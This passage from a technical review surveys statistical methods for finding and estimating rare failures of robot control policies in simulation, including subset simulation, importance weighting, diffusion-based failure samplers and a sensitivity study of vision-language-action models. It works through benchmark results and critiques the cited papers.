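None of this works with a yes-or-no outcome. If a policy fails once in 1,000 tries, about 999 of the first 1,000 rollouts tie, so the engineer cannot pick the worst hundred. Some graded scores have the same defect. The final distance between the banana and the bowl is zero in every success, so it ranks failures by severity but cannot identify which success came closest to failing. The smallest gap between the arm and an obstacle during the rollout, or the lowest grip force while lifting, would rank the successes.

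### Posterior estimation as a rare event

Chiachio and colleagues speed up approximate Bayesian computation by treating a close match between simulated and observed data as the rare event and running subset simulation on it. The distance between the simulated and observed data replaces the cost, and a decreasing series of tolerances, ε₁ > ε₂ > … > ε, replaces the thresholds. They recommend keeping the closest fifth of the samples at each level.

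For the ball that landed at 13 metres, the first level might keep throws within 3 metres of that distance, the next within 1 metre, and so on. The angles left at the end are samples from the approximate posterior. The product of the factors estimates the probability that a simulated throw matches the observation. Statisticians use this probability to compare rival models. Chiachio and colleagues report that, in two examples with synthetic data, the method took less computation than other staged forms of approximate Bayesian computation and was at least as accurate.

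In rejection sampling, each failing rollout counted as an exact match. The staged version can do the same if the distance is J* − J for a success and zero for a failure. The product of the factors is then the failure rate, and the remaining samples follow the failure distribution. Estimating a posterior and estimating where a policy fails are therefore the same computation. An engineer could use the same program to infer the friction of a real table from a recording and to find the frictions at which the policy drops objects.

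### Policies that act at random

Subset simulation assumes that a setting determines its cost, but a policy that draws random numbers can produce different costs in the same setting. In the friction example, 1,000 rollouts produce about 108 failures, but only about 81 of those would fail again if repeated with new random draws. A program that reran its survivors and kept those that failed again would therefore overestimate the share of slippery objects among failures, drifting from the true 83% towards the 99.6% given earlier for settings that fail twice.

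The solution is to include the randomness in the input. Chiachio and colleagues define each sample as a setting together with its simulated outcome. For a robot, every new proposal gets a fresh rollout, and an accepted setting keeps its recorded cost permanently. The chain can run without computing the likelihood because the probability of the simulated outcome appears in both the target and the proposal and cancels. However, a fresh rollout discards the random draws that led to an earlier failure. If a chain has reached a failure with an ordinary object, only 2% of its proposals with other ordinary objects will also fail, so the chain repeats the same setting many times.

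An engineer can avoid this by storing the random draws and changing them slightly at each step, along with friction and the other parameters. This adds thousands of inputs, but Chiachio and colleagues note that accepting or rejecting each input separately works well with 1,000 to 10,000 inputs. The software must expose every draw. Neighbouring random seeds produce unrelated numbers, so changing the seed by one is not a small step.

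### Simulate, fit, propose again

Neural posterior estimation can also run in stages. The engineer simulates a batch of conditions drawn from the operating distribution, fits q(θ|F), draws the next batch from that fit, and retrains on all the rollouts. Deistler and colleagues note that this sequential approach improves accuracy and uses simulations more efficiently by focusing on one observation.

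The first batch may contain no failures, so early rounds usually fit the sampler to the worst rollouts instead, and later rounds use a stricter threshold, much as in subset simulation. The failure sampler DiFS does this with a diffusion model. In ROBOGATE, Kim uses a simple two-stage version of the same idea, drawing the second batch near the boundary between success and failure.

Drawing conditions from a proposal p̃(θ) changes what the network learns. The simulated pairs now have density p̃(θ)p(x|θ), so the loss is lowest at

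q(θ|x) ∝ p̃(θ) p(x|θ) ∝ p(θ|x) × p̃(θ)/p(θ).

The network overstates the probability of any condition that the proposal oversampled. To correct this, multiply each rollout's loss by the weight w(θ) = p(θ)/p̃(θ). The average loss becomes

−∫∫ p̃(θ) p(x|θ) [p(θ)/p̃(θ)] log q(θ|x) dx dθ = −∫∫ p(θ) p(x|θ) log q(θ|x) dx dθ.

The proposal cancels, leaving the original loss. This requires the proposal to give nonzero probability to every condition under which the policy can fail.

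Suppose half of the 1,000 rollouts in the friction example use slippery objects, instead of the usual tenth. They produce about 450 slippery failures and 10 ordinary ones. Without a correction, we would estimate that 98% of failures occur at friction below 0.1. Each slippery failure gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each ordinary one a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so the weighted counts are 90 and 18. These give the correct failure rate of 0.108 and the correct share of slippery failures, 83%.

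### Effective sample size

Unequal weights waste some of the data. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw²,

which equals the number of samples when all weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. For the 460 failures above it is 108²/50.4 = 231. The table gives expected figures for three proposals, each with 1,000 rollouts.

| Rollouts with friction below 0.1 | Slippery and ordinary failures | Effective sample size of the failures | 95% error in the failure rate of 0.108 | 95% error in the 83% share |
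|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (plain sampling) | 90 and 18 | 108 | ±0.019 | ±7 points |
| 50% | 450 and 10 | 231 | ±0.012 | ±9 points |
| 90% | 810 and 2 | 68 | ±0.025 | ±19 points |

Running half the rollouts on slippery objects more than doubles the effective sample size and makes the estimate of the failure rate more precise. But the estimate of the share becomes less precise, because it now depends on ten ordinary failures. A high effective sample size therefore doesn't guarantee that every estimate is precise.

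A high effective sample size can also hide a serious error. Suppose 990 of 1,000 rollouts use slippery objects and only ten use ordinary ones. In 82% of such studies, none of those ten fails. All the observed failures then have the same weight, so their effective sample size is about 891, the highest possible. An engineer would estimate a failure rate of 0.09 and conclude that ordinary objects never cause failures. The estimate is still correct on average, because about one study in six includes a single failure with an ordinary object, which has a weight of 90 and raises the estimate to about 0.18. But an engineer who runs only one study will probably get the lower estimate.

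### Ways to avoid large weights

Greenberg, Nonnenmacher and Macke (2019), in *Automatic Posterior Transformation for Likelihood-Free Inference*, replace the weights with a guessing task, known as the atomic-proposal correction. Take a rollout's outcome x and a short list of candidate settings, one of which produced it. If each candidate was equally likely beforehand, the probability that θᵢ produced x is p(x|θᵢ) divided by the sum of the same quantity over the list. Since p(x|θ) is proportional to p(θ|x)/p(θ), the network can compute this probability as

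[q(θᵢ|x)/p(θᵢ)] / Σⱼ [q(θⱼ|x)/p(θⱼ)],

and training raises it for the true setting. For a failure with candidate frictions of 0.05 and 0.5, the correct answer is 0.9/0.92, or 98%, in favour of 0.05. The proposal density never appears, so no rollout can receive an enormous weight. But the task only constrains the relative heights of q at settings that appear on the lists. The network may therefore put probability on impossible conditions, such as negative friction, and the engineer has to discard those samples.

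*Truncated proposals for scalable and hassle-free simulation-based inference* (Deistler, Gonçalves and Macke, 2022) draws from the operating distribution, but only inside the region that holds nearly all of the current posterior estimate, such as 99.99%. Inside that region p(θ)/p̃(θ) is constant, so ordinary training needs no correction. This works well if failures occupy a small part of the space. It saves no rollouts in the friction example, where ordinary objects sometimes fail at every friction value, so the region has to cover the full range. If the first estimate misses a failure region, truncation excludes it from all later rounds.

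For a yes-or-no outcome, an engineer can often avoid the issue by fitting the failure map, because the probability of failure at a given friction doesn't depend on how often the proposal samples that friction. In the example with half the rollouts on slippery objects, the unweighted failure fractions are 450/500 = 0.9 and 10/500 = 0.02, which are already correct. The classifier must still be flexible enough to fit both regions, and it needs rollouts in each.

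### Missing a second failure region

Suppose that drops and collisions each happen in 0.05% of rollouts for the earlier robot, whose drops had many near misses and whose collisions had none. The first 1,000 rollouts of subset simulation contain no collision 61% of the time. The surviving rollouts are then all near-drops, and the chains move towards more drops. The estimated failure rate is about half the true one, as it would be in most repeat runs.

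*Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (Helal and Elvira, 2026) introduces FAMIS, a sampler for problems with several failure regions. FAMIS draws conditions from a mixture of Gaussians that all pass through one shared normalizing flow. Training fits the mixture to a softened failure criterion that sharpens over 700 rounds, and a repulsion term in the loss pushes the components apart. During training, some samples also come from a very broad distribution, in case they land in a region that no component covers. In the standard set-up, each round uses 100 simulator runs, and 2,000 weighted runs at the end are used to estimate the failure rate, for a total of 72,000 runs.

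In one of their tests, two standard normal inputs cause a failure when their product is above 10 or below −10, which gives four failure regions with a combined probability of about one in 92,000. A mixture with two components had a relative error of 51% with 50 runs per round and 38% with 1,000. Missing two of the four regions would produce an error of 50%. Using four components reduced the errors to 3.3% and 1.4%. The four-component mixture was far more accurate with 37,000 runs in total than the two-component mixture was with 702,000.

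Engineers rarely know the number of failure regions in advance. Adding components requires no extra simulator runs, but it can make training less stable. In a test with 50 runs per round on a problem with four elongated failure branches, the error was 18% with four components and 8% with two. The failure probability in that problem is 2.9%, which is too high for FAMIS to be worthwhile. With 72,000 runs, the best error FAMIS achieved was 5.0%, while the formula for plain sampling gives 2.2%.

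A sampler can give nearly the same estimate on every run and still miss failure regions. In a test with 51 inputs, Helal and Elvira ran an earlier flow-based sampler, REIN, 100 times. Its estimates varied by only 3%, but their average was less than a quarter of the true failure probability. The exact size of the error is unclear, because the paper also lists an average logarithmic error of 6.05 for REIN, whereas the other two figures imply about 1.5. FAMIS came within 1% of the true probability on average. All of these tests use mathematical formulas instead of a simulator, and both samplers need a graded margin.

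FAMIS could itself miss a region, because its final 2,000 runs come only from the learned mixture. A safer design draws some of the final rollouts from the operating distribution. If 10% do, the proposal density is at least a tenth of p(θ) everywhere, so no weight can exceed 10. Those rollouts can also reveal a failure type that the search missed. In the example with drops and collisions, 2,800 plain rollouts would include at least one collision about 75% of the time.

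### Steering a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates a sample by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues, 2026) introduces DireSMC, a method that directs this process towards a rare event. DireSMC generates many samples in parallel. At each step it nudges every sample in the direction that makes the event more likely, and updates the sample's weight to correct for the nudge. When the effective sample size falls below a chosen fraction of the number of samples, the method copies samples with large weights and drops those with small ones. It then moves the copies slightly so that they differ. The final weighted samples give the probability of the event and a set of examples.

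Subedi and colleagues tested DireSMC on a diffusion model trained to imitate a climate simulator. They estimated the probability of an unusually hot and dry July in the Pacific Northwest, using 1,024 samples per run and about 10 million plain samples as the reference:

| Reference probability | Average estimate divided by reference | Relative error of one run | Speed-up over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
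| 0.00314 | 0.97 | 7% | 9 times |
| 0.000212 | 0.99 | 11% | 47 times |
| 0.0000139 | 1.04 | 8% | 1,413 times |

The error stays near 10% while the event becomes over 200 times rarer, so most of the growth in the speed-up comes from plain sampling getting worse. The speed-ups already account for the extra computation for steering, which, based on these figures, is roughly seven or eight times the computation for a plain sample.

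The estimated probability is for the distribution that the diffusion model generates, so any error in the model carries over to the estimate. A robot study might use a diffusion model to generate scenes, including their objects, positions and lighting, and steer it towards scenes in which the policy fails. The steering formula in the climate tests relies on the event being defined by a threshold on simple averages, such as the mean temperature of a region. A rollout's result depends on the scene through the policy and the physics, so the engineer would need a substitute for the rollout that is easy to differentiate, such as a fitted failure map. The engineer would then need to run real rollouts only on the finished scenes.

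Subedi and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the estimate is correct on average for the model's own output, however poorly the substitute steers. In practice, the step that moves the copies is approximate and adds a small bias. A poor substitute would mainly make the estimate more variable. If it steered every scene towards slippery objects, most studies would miss the failures with ordinary objects and report too low a failure rate, as in the friction example with 99% of rollouts on slippery objects.

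## Benchmark experiments that compare failure samplers

A sampler's output doesn't show whether it has missed a type of failure, so researchers test samplers on systems simple enough to run millions of times. They find the true failures by plain sampling and compare them with the failures a faster method finds. Groups at Stanford and MIT published most of the tests below in 2023 and 2024.

Many of these problems have far more parameters than the friction example because the disturbance changes at every time step. A gust that pushes a pendulum at each of 100 steps counts as 100 parameters. The papers also report how often a sampler's rollouts fail. They call this the failure rate, but "hit rate" is less confusing because it describes the sampler rather than the policy.

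### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo over whole trajectories

Delecki and colleagues (2023) treated a whole sequence of disturbances as one unknown and sampled it with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a form of MCMC that takes long steps. HMC treats the current sequence as a ball on a landscape whose valleys are the likely failures. It gives the ball a random push, follows its motion, and accepts or rejects the point where it stops. Computing the landscape's slope requires differentiating the entire rollout, including the policy and the physics. A yes-or-no failure condition would leave the landscape flat among successes, so they used a softened condition based on each rollout's distance from failure.

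The experiments used three systems. A small neural network balanced a pendulum against random torques over 50 time steps, and failed if the pendulum tilted more than 0.5 radians. A rule-based car approached a pedestrian, using noisy measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. A neural network landed a spacecraft using noisy instruments, and failed if the spacecraft touched down faster than 6 metres per second. The baselines were plain sampling and particle Gibbs, an MCMC method that needs no gradients.

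| System | Samples per method | Hit rate, HMC | Hit rate, particle Gibbs | Hit rate, plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 10,000 | 98% | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 20,000 | 78% | 17% | 0.05% |
| Lunar lander | 30,000 | 16% | 0.024% | 0.003% |

Each HMC sample takes longer than a plain one because the sampler has to simulate and differentiate several rollouts. On the pendulum, HMC ran for 22 minutes and plain sampling for 2. The paper reports that HMC still finds 5 to 10 times as many failures per second overall. Its hit rates and run times imply a higher ratio, about 30 on the pendulum and 100 or more on the other two benchmarks. The real gain is smaller because HMC samples are correlated.

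HMC found pendulum failures in both directions, and the network seemed to resist pushes in the positive direction better. But HMC appears to have sampled the two directions in the wrong proportions. The roughly 30 failures from plain sampling are exact draws from the failure distribution, and their average log-likelihood is −18.4. The HMC average is −24.7, so HMC produced too many unlikely failures. The paper gives averages of −28.1 for falls in the positive direction and −17.4 for falls in the negative direction. If those averages hold for both methods, about two thirds of the HMC failures were in the positive direction, compared with about a tenth of the failures from plain sampling.

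A likely reason is that each chain stays on the side where it starts. Ten chains will probably find both sides, but the share of samples on each side then depends on how many chains started there. The sampler is therefore useful for finding examples of each kind of fall, but the 30 plain failures are a better guide to which kind is more common.

The study measured how widely the failures spread by placing a grid over the space of disturbances and scoring how close each grid point was to a sampled failure. HMC scored 0.75 on the pendulum, and plain sampling scored 0.024. This score increases with variety, even when the added failures would almost never happen, and it doesn't compare the samples with the true distribution.

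### Bayesian safety validation

Differentiating a rollout is impossible for most simulators, and many tests return only success or failure. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, fit a Gaussian process to yes-or-no outcomes and use it to choose the next conditions. Let f̂(θ) be the fitted failure map, σ̂(θ) its error bar, and t the number of the current round. Each round runs the system at three settings:

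1. An exploratory setting, where σ̂(θ) p(θ)^(1/αt) is largest. The constant α controls how quickly the exponent shrinks. The search starts among common conditions and spreads to rare ones.
2. A setting near the edge of a failure region, where [f̂(1 − f̂) + 0.1σ̂] p(θ)^(1/αt) is largest. The product f̂(1 − f̂) peaks where the predicted failure probability is one half.
3. A probable failure, drawn from the operating distribution within the region where f̂ + 0.1σ̂ is at least one half.

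The final failure rate estimate comes from evaluating the fitted map on a 500-by-500 grid and weighting the values by the operating distribution.

Moss and colleagues compared this adaptive method with four ways of spreading the rollouts that don't use earlier results: uniform random points, a regular grid, and two schemes that space points more evenly than random sampling does. For all five methods, they fit the same Gaussian process to 999 rollouts of two-parameter problems with known answers. On a problem with one curved failure region, the adaptive method's error in the failure rate was 0.7%, against 26% to 58% for the others. On a problem with two square regions, its error was also 0.7%, against 17% to 27% for the others. On a third problem, where failures were much more common, evenly spaced points did nearly as well as the adaptive method.

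The fixed schemes still classified about 99% of the space correctly, and their remaining mistakes lay along the edge of the failure region. In the curved problem, the operating distribution barely reached that region, so nearly all of the failure rate came from the edge. Mistakes there can therefore make the estimated failure rate wrong by half, even when the failure map looks almost perfect on a plot.

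In another test, they used only some of the three rules, with 90 rollouts on the problem with two squares:

| Rules used | Hit rate | Error in the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 4% | 4.4% |
| Boundary only | 41% | 94% |
| Probable failures only | 71% | 22% |
| All three | 30% | 3.6% |

The boundary rule alone tends to keep refining the first region it finds, so it can produce many failures and still miss a square. Exploration alone found the fewest failures, but its estimate was nearly as accurate as the full method's, so hit rate was a poor basis for choosing a sampler here.

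They then tested a neural network that finds runways in camera images, using pictures from a flight simulator. The two parameters were the angle of the approach and the distance to the runway. The network missed the runway in 571 of 999 images, and the estimated failure rate was 0.58%. Plain sampling would have produced about six failures in the same number of images. The study gives no true failure rate for comparison, although about 17,000 plain samples would have been enough to check the estimate with a relative standard error of 10%. The network is a realistic test subject, but neither the grid nor the Gaussian process would extend easily from two parameters to eight.

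### Finding failures in order to repair them

Dawson and Fan look for failures so they can retrain the policy on them. Their method alternates between sampling conditions that are difficult for the current policy and sampling policies that handle them. Their test problems include a drone swarm that must stay in radio contact in a wind field described by 1,280 numbers, a power grid with up to 80 unreliable lines, and robots searching for hidden targets.

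The comparison tested whether each method could predict the failures that remained after it repaired a policy. It compared the policy's cost on the predicted failures with its cost in 100,000 random conditions after each repair. One baseline trained on random conditions, and the other used gradient descent to find bad ones. On the swarm and the power grid, the policy appeared to handle every failure that either baseline predicted, but the random tests showed a long tail of bad outcomes. Only the sampling method predicted the worst outcomes accurately. This is strong evidence against relying on a short list of repaired counterexamples, but the comparison measured the severity of the worst cases, not the share of each type of failure.

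The method works with or without gradients. Using gradients cut the number of rounds by more than half on several problems, but each round took two to three times as long. Dawson and Fan also prove that the number of steps grows only polynomially with the number of parameters, if the cost function is smooth and the operating distribution dominates far from its centre. The bound can still be very large, because it includes the factor exp(40LR²), where L measures how sharply the slope of the cost function can change and R is the radius of the region in which the problem may have several peaks. This factor is about 2 × 10¹⁷ when L and R are both 1. The smoothness assumption also fails when rigid objects touch, which happens in nearly every manipulation task.

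RADIUM, the 2024 successor, added policies that act on camera images. These policies had 64,000 to 266,000 weights. Dawson and colleagues tested 12 environments with 4 to 1,280 uncertain parameters, including driving, drone flight and grasping. They found no existing simulator that could differentiate both physics and images, so they wrote their own, with simple shapes and lighting. Differentiating a drone rollout increased its running time from 0.39 to 1.77 seconds.

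All methods had the same sample budget, and the test set was 1,000 random conditions. Without cameras, the gradient version of RADIUM produced policies with lower failure rates than ordinary gradient descent. With cameras, gradient descent did no better than a gradient-free search, possibly because gradients become erratic when one object passes in front of another. RADIUM is less affected because its sampler can reject a bad step.

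They also ran a driving policy on a model car one tenth of full size, in conditions drawn at random from the operating distribution:

| Policy | Failures in 1,000 simulated rollouts | Failures in 20 hardware rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.4% | 5 (25%) |
| Repaired | 0.6% | 1 (5%) |

The paper describes the repaired policy as five times safer because it failed once in 20 hardware rollouts, while the original failed five times in 20. The direction agrees with the simulation, but the hardware sample is small. If the repair had made no difference, the six failures would still split at least this favourably about 9% of the time. The evidence for a gap between simulation and hardware is stronger. A policy with the simulated failure rate of 4.4% would fail five or more times in 20 rollouts only about once in 700 such experiments. The repair seems to have carried over to the car, but the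 simulated failure rate was much too low.

### DiFS and the brute-force reference

The most direct comparison with a true failure distribution comes from Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*. Their method, DiFS, trains a diffusion model to generate a sequence of disturbances for any requested failure margin, where a lower margin means a worse rollout. It works in rounds:

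1. Draw 10,000 sequences from the operating distribution, run the controller on each, and record the margins.
2. Train the model on these pairs, and set a threshold so that half of the batch lies below it (30% in the largest problem).
3. Ask the model for 10,000 new sequences, with requested margins spread evenly between the threshold and failure, and run the controller on them.
4. Reset the threshold from the new batch, retrain on the worst rollouts from all rounds, and repeat until the threshold reaches failure.

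This resembles subset simulation, but DiFS can target margins worse than any it has seen. This matters for rare failures because halving the probability in each of ten rounds reaches only one in 1,024, whereas ten rounds of DiFS were enough for a lander that fails about once in two million tries. On a two-parameter problem, DiFS took four rounds on average, compared with eight for a version that could not target a margin.

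In later rounds, DiFS trains on sequences that the model generated and doesn't weight them to correct for this. The procedure doesn't guarantee that the final samples have the right proportions, so most of the evidence that they do comes from comparing them with the true failures. DiFS also gives no estimate of the policy's failure rate.

For the reference, they ran plain sampling on five problems. The times are for a single processor core:

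| Problem | Parameters | DiFS rollouts | Failure rate | Plain rollouts | Days for plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable formula | 2 | 50,000 | 1 in 270,000 | 10 million | 0 |
| Pendulum | 100 | 50,000 | 1 in 4,800 | 20 million | 3.5 |
| Road intersection | 96 | 100,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 6 million | 4.2 |
| Lunar lander | 400 | 100,000 | 1 in 1.8 million | 2 billion | 520 |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | 1,200 | 100,000 | 1 in 9,100 | 10 million | 4.7 |

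The rate for the formula follows from its definition, but the value printed in the paper is about ten times higher. In the lander problem, 100,000 plain rollouts would have had about a 5% chance of containing at least one failure.

### Scoring a set of samples

The study compares 1,000 true failures with 1,000 samples from each method and reports coverage, density and hit rate. Coverage and density use a ball around each true failure, just large enough to reach its fifth-nearest neighbour among the other true failures. Coverage is the share of these balls that contain at least one generated sample. Density is the number of balls that contain a given generated sample, averaged over all generated samples and divided by five.

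A perfect sampler has an expected density of 1. Its expected coverage is about 97%, because a ball can contain no generated points by chance. This happens when the five points nearest to a true failure, counting true and generated ones together, are all true. Each of the five is equally likely to be true or generated, so the probability is 1/2⁵, or about 3%.

Suppose a robot's true failures are 900 drops and 100 collisions, and the two kinds are far apart. The expected scores for four samplers, each of which produces only failures, are:

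| Sampler | Hit rate | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct proportions | 100% | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Drops only | 100% | 1.0 | 0.88 |
| Half drops, half collisions | 100% | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| One typical drop, repeated 1,000 times | 100% | about 1 | 0.005 |

Hit rate and density cannot distinguish these samplers. Coverage identifies the one that repeats the same drop, but the sampler that has never found a collision still scores 0.88, even though collisions make up a tenth of all failures. The sampler whose failures are half collisions scores slightly higher, although it overstates their share by a factor of five.

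This coverage also differs from the coverage used to test calibration. The sampler whose failures are half collisions has high sample coverage because it reaches nearly every kind of failure. But a calibration test would reject it, because only 10% of actual failures are collisions.

### How DiFS scored

On the two hardest problems, the average scores over five runs were:

| Problem | Sampler | Hit rate | Density | Coverage |
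|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | DiFS | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Lunar lander | Adaptive stress testing | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Lunar lander | Cross-entropy method | 0 | none | none |
| F-16 | DiFS | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| F-16 | Adaptive stress testing | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.002 |
| F-16 | Cross-entropy method | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.34 |

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely failure. On the lander, it had the best hit rate but almost no coverage, much like the sampler that repeats one drop. The cross-entropy method fits two Gaussians to the worst rollouts and refits them each round, but it never found a lander failure. DiFS used the same number of rollouts as these two methods, so its advantage in coverage is convincing.

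DiFS matches the coverage of a perfect sampler on the F-16 problem, which has 1,200 parameters, but the number of parameters overstates the difficulty. The study found separate failure types only in the pendulum and the lander, so the F-16 problem seems to have just one cluster of failures to find. The lander failed when a steady error in its measured position and angle made it drift to one side or the other. The pendulum fell when the random torques added up to a steady push in one direction. An engineer could describe much of this behaviour with one or two numbers instead of hundreds.

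DiFS's coverage of 0.88 on the lander happens to equal that of the sampler that missed every collision. Plots of the sampled landings show drift to both sides, so DiFS did not miss a whole side, but the coverage score alone could not have shown this. On the two-variable formula, the easiest problem to inspect, DiFS's coverage was 0.84, well short of 0.97.

None of the controllers in the DiFS tests is a learned policy. A fixed formula balances the pendulum, a set of rules drives the car, a hand-written heuristic lands the spacecraft, and a conventional autopilot flies the F-16. Their safety margins mostly change gradually as the disturbances grow, so the diffusion model can use near misses to find failures. A neural policy that misidentifies an object may fail abruptly, without a series of near misses. Good scores in a single simulator also provide no evidence about the real aircraft.

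### Tilting a learned model of scenarios

More recent work also uses diffusion models, but its aim has moved back towards finding counterexamples. Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, first train a diffusion model on pairs of conditions and the trajectories they produce. They then leave that model unchanged and learn a score S that should be higher for scenarios closer to failure. The search draws from

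p(θ) exp(βS(θ)) / Z,

where β sets the strength of the tilt and Z makes the total probability 1. (In the paper, θ stands here for the conditions together with the trajectory.) The simulator runs only the most promising candidate in each round, and its result improves the score. This saves rollouts, because the diffusion model does most of the searching.

Tilting raises the share of failures exactly when the average of exp(βS) is higher among failures than among successes. Suppose a policy fails once in 1,000 tries and every failure scores higher than every success by at least m. If βm = 5, at least 13% of the tilted samples are failures, and if βm = 10, at least 96% are. A weaker score limits the benefit. If failures score evenly between 0.5 and 1 and successes evenly between 0 and 1, even an unlimited tilt only doubles the odds of failure, to about one in 500. (A corollary in the paper,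 as printed, claims that the share approaches 100% under conditions that this example satisfies.)

Khandait and colleagues argue that choosing conditions and trajectories together has an advantage over choosing conditions alone. In the friction example, no choice of friction raises the hit rate above 0.9, because even the most slippery objects sometimes stay in the gripper. Tilting conditions and trajectories jointly can select the trajectories in which the objects fall. But this selection happens only inside the learned model. When an engineer runs the chosen friction in the simulator, the random draws are new and the hit rate is again at most 0.9. Khandait and colleagues note that when the simulator is deterministic, tilting both is equivalent to tilting the conditions alone.

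The DiffTilt paper tests its method on problems from ARCH-COMP, a competition for verification software, and on a new problem with a tractor and trailer. It reports that DiffTilt found failures at least as well as existing methods. The tractor problem treats reaching a parking position as the event to find, so it measures how well the search hits a small target but gives little information about how a driving policy fails.

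Running each counterexample in the simulator confirms that the policy fails there, but it doesn't correct the counterexamples' relative frequencies. Khandait and colleagues warn that a strong tilt magnifies the diffusion model's errors wherever the score is high, which can distort those frequencies.

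## Simulation studies of learned manipulation policies

Most of the controllers in the benchmark tests were formulas or hand-written rules. Many robotics groups now instead use vision-language-action (VLA) models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In 2026, several groups studied where such policies fail in simulation. Of the studies below, only NVIDIA's RoboLab uses neural posterior estimation.

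### How RoboLab estimates a posterior

Yang and colleagues tested five models fine-tuned on recordings from one type of real robot arm. The best, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 28% of rollouts across the benchmark's 120 tasks. For the sensitivity analysis, they varied the lighting, textures, object positions and camera poses in two easy tasks, the banana task and a version that adds a cube. They reported results for π0.5 and two related models, π0-FAST and π0.

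They estimated posteriors only for the camera and object poses. A camera pose has three numbers for position and three for orientation, and they reduced these to one displacement from the usual pose:

d = ‖p − p_ref‖ + β × (angle of rotation from q_ref).

Here p is the position in metres, q_ref is the usual orientation, the angle is in radians and β is 1. Turning a camera by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) therefore counts as much as moving it 10 centimetres. The environment parameters θ are the displacements of the external camera and the wrist camera. For objects, the reference point is the robot's base.

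The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the policy under varied conditions and record each rollout as a success or a failure.
2. Train a network on the pairs for 50 passes through the data, using the standard NPE loss. The camera analysis has only continuous parameters, so it doesn't use the network's ability to handle discrete ones.
3. Draw 5,000 samples from the network's density for success.
4. Weight each sample by 1/p̃(θ), where p̃ is an estimate of how densely the experiments sampled conditions near θ. The estimate comes from placing a Gaussian bump on every rollout and adding the bumps up, a method called kernel density estimation. The weights are meant to give the posterior under a uniform prior.

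In the posteriors, successes clustered where the wrist camera was close to its usual pose, whereas the external camera could move further without reducing success. Successes also peaked when the object was about 0.5 metres from the robot, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the arm's reach.

### The success rates behind the posteriors

| Change | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light colour | 96.7% | 93.3% | 6.7% |
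| Shadows | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Dim light | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Overexposed | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Background | 85% | 70% | 25% |
| Table texture | 87.5% | 60% | 22.5% |
| Object moved up to 10 cm | 95% | 55% | 22.5% |
| Object moved up to 20 cm | 95% | 40% | 20% |
| Object moved up to 30 cm | 62.5% | 35% | 17.5% |
| External camera moved | 85% | 45% | 50% |
| Wrist camera moved | 60% | 25% | 10% |

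Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the models were robust to lighting, with success rates of 90% to 100%, describes π0.5 well but not π0. π0 succeeded in 70% of rollouts in dim light and in none when the scene was overexposed. With ten rollouts in each condition, chance would produce such a split about once in 650 experiments. The table also has no row for unchanged conditions, so readers can't tell from it how much any change lowered the success rate.

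The camera percentages are all multiples of 5, and the paper mentions ten rollouts each, so there were most likely 20 rollouts per policy, ten for each task. The camera posteriors would then be based on about 29 successes for π0.5 and about 12 for π0. Some of the object-position percentages require at least 40 rollouts.

### Does the wrist camera matter more?

Each of the three policies ran 20 rollouts per camera test. Together they succeeded in 36 of 60 rollouts when the external camera moved and 19 of 60 when the wrist camera moved. If the two changes were equally harmful and the rollouts independent, a gap at least this wide would appear about once in 500 experiments. The counts alone are therefore fairly good evidence that the wrist-camera test was harder. They don't show that the policies are more sensitive per centimetre to wrist-camera movement, because the paper's text doesn't include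 the distance each camera moved.

The posterior should show how success falls as the displacement grows, which the counts do not. But the separate rows suggest that only one camera moved at a time. If so, the wrist displacement was exactly zero in every external-camera rollout, and those rollouts supplied 10 of the 12 successes for π0. A density fitted to the successes would then put 83% of its probability at zero wrist displacement and 17% at zero external-camera displacement, even if the size of the displacement made no difference. For π0.5, the two shares are 59% and 41%. The wrist posterior could therefore look sharper simply because the two tests had different success rates.

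The weights in step 4 should remove this effect, since the experiments oversampled zero, but whether they do depends on the width of the Gaussian bumps. For 40 rollouts and two parameters, a common rule makes each bump about half as wide as the standard deviation of the data, which smooths the spike at zero into a low, broad peak. If the network has learned a sharp spike, dividing it by this broad peak leaves most of the spike in place. Yang and colleagues define the effective sample size for this correction but do not report its value.

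Reducing a pose to one distance also changes the prior. Suppose a camera is equally likely to be anywhere within 10 centimetres of its mount. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so only 0.1% of those positions lie within 1 centimetre of the mount. A prior that is uniform in distance puts 10% there. Now suppose the success rate falls linearly from 100% at the mount to zero at 10 centimetres. Under the uniform-distance prior, successes are most common at zero and have a median displacement of 2.9 centimetres. Under the uniform-position prior, they are most common at 6.7 centimetres and have a median of 6.1. The policy is the same in both cases, but the uniform-distance prior makes it look as if the camera has to stay almost exactly in place.

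### The peak at half a metre

The table gives evidence that π0.5 succeeds less often when objects are moved farther. Its success rate was 95% when objects moved up to 20 centimetres and 62.5% when they moved up to 30. If the positions were uniform over a disc or a square, 56% of those in the wider test lay beyond 20 centimetres, and the success rate there must have been about 37%, give or take 27 points, to bring the average down to 62.5%. The evidence is weaker for π0-FAST, and the figures for π0 show no clear trend.

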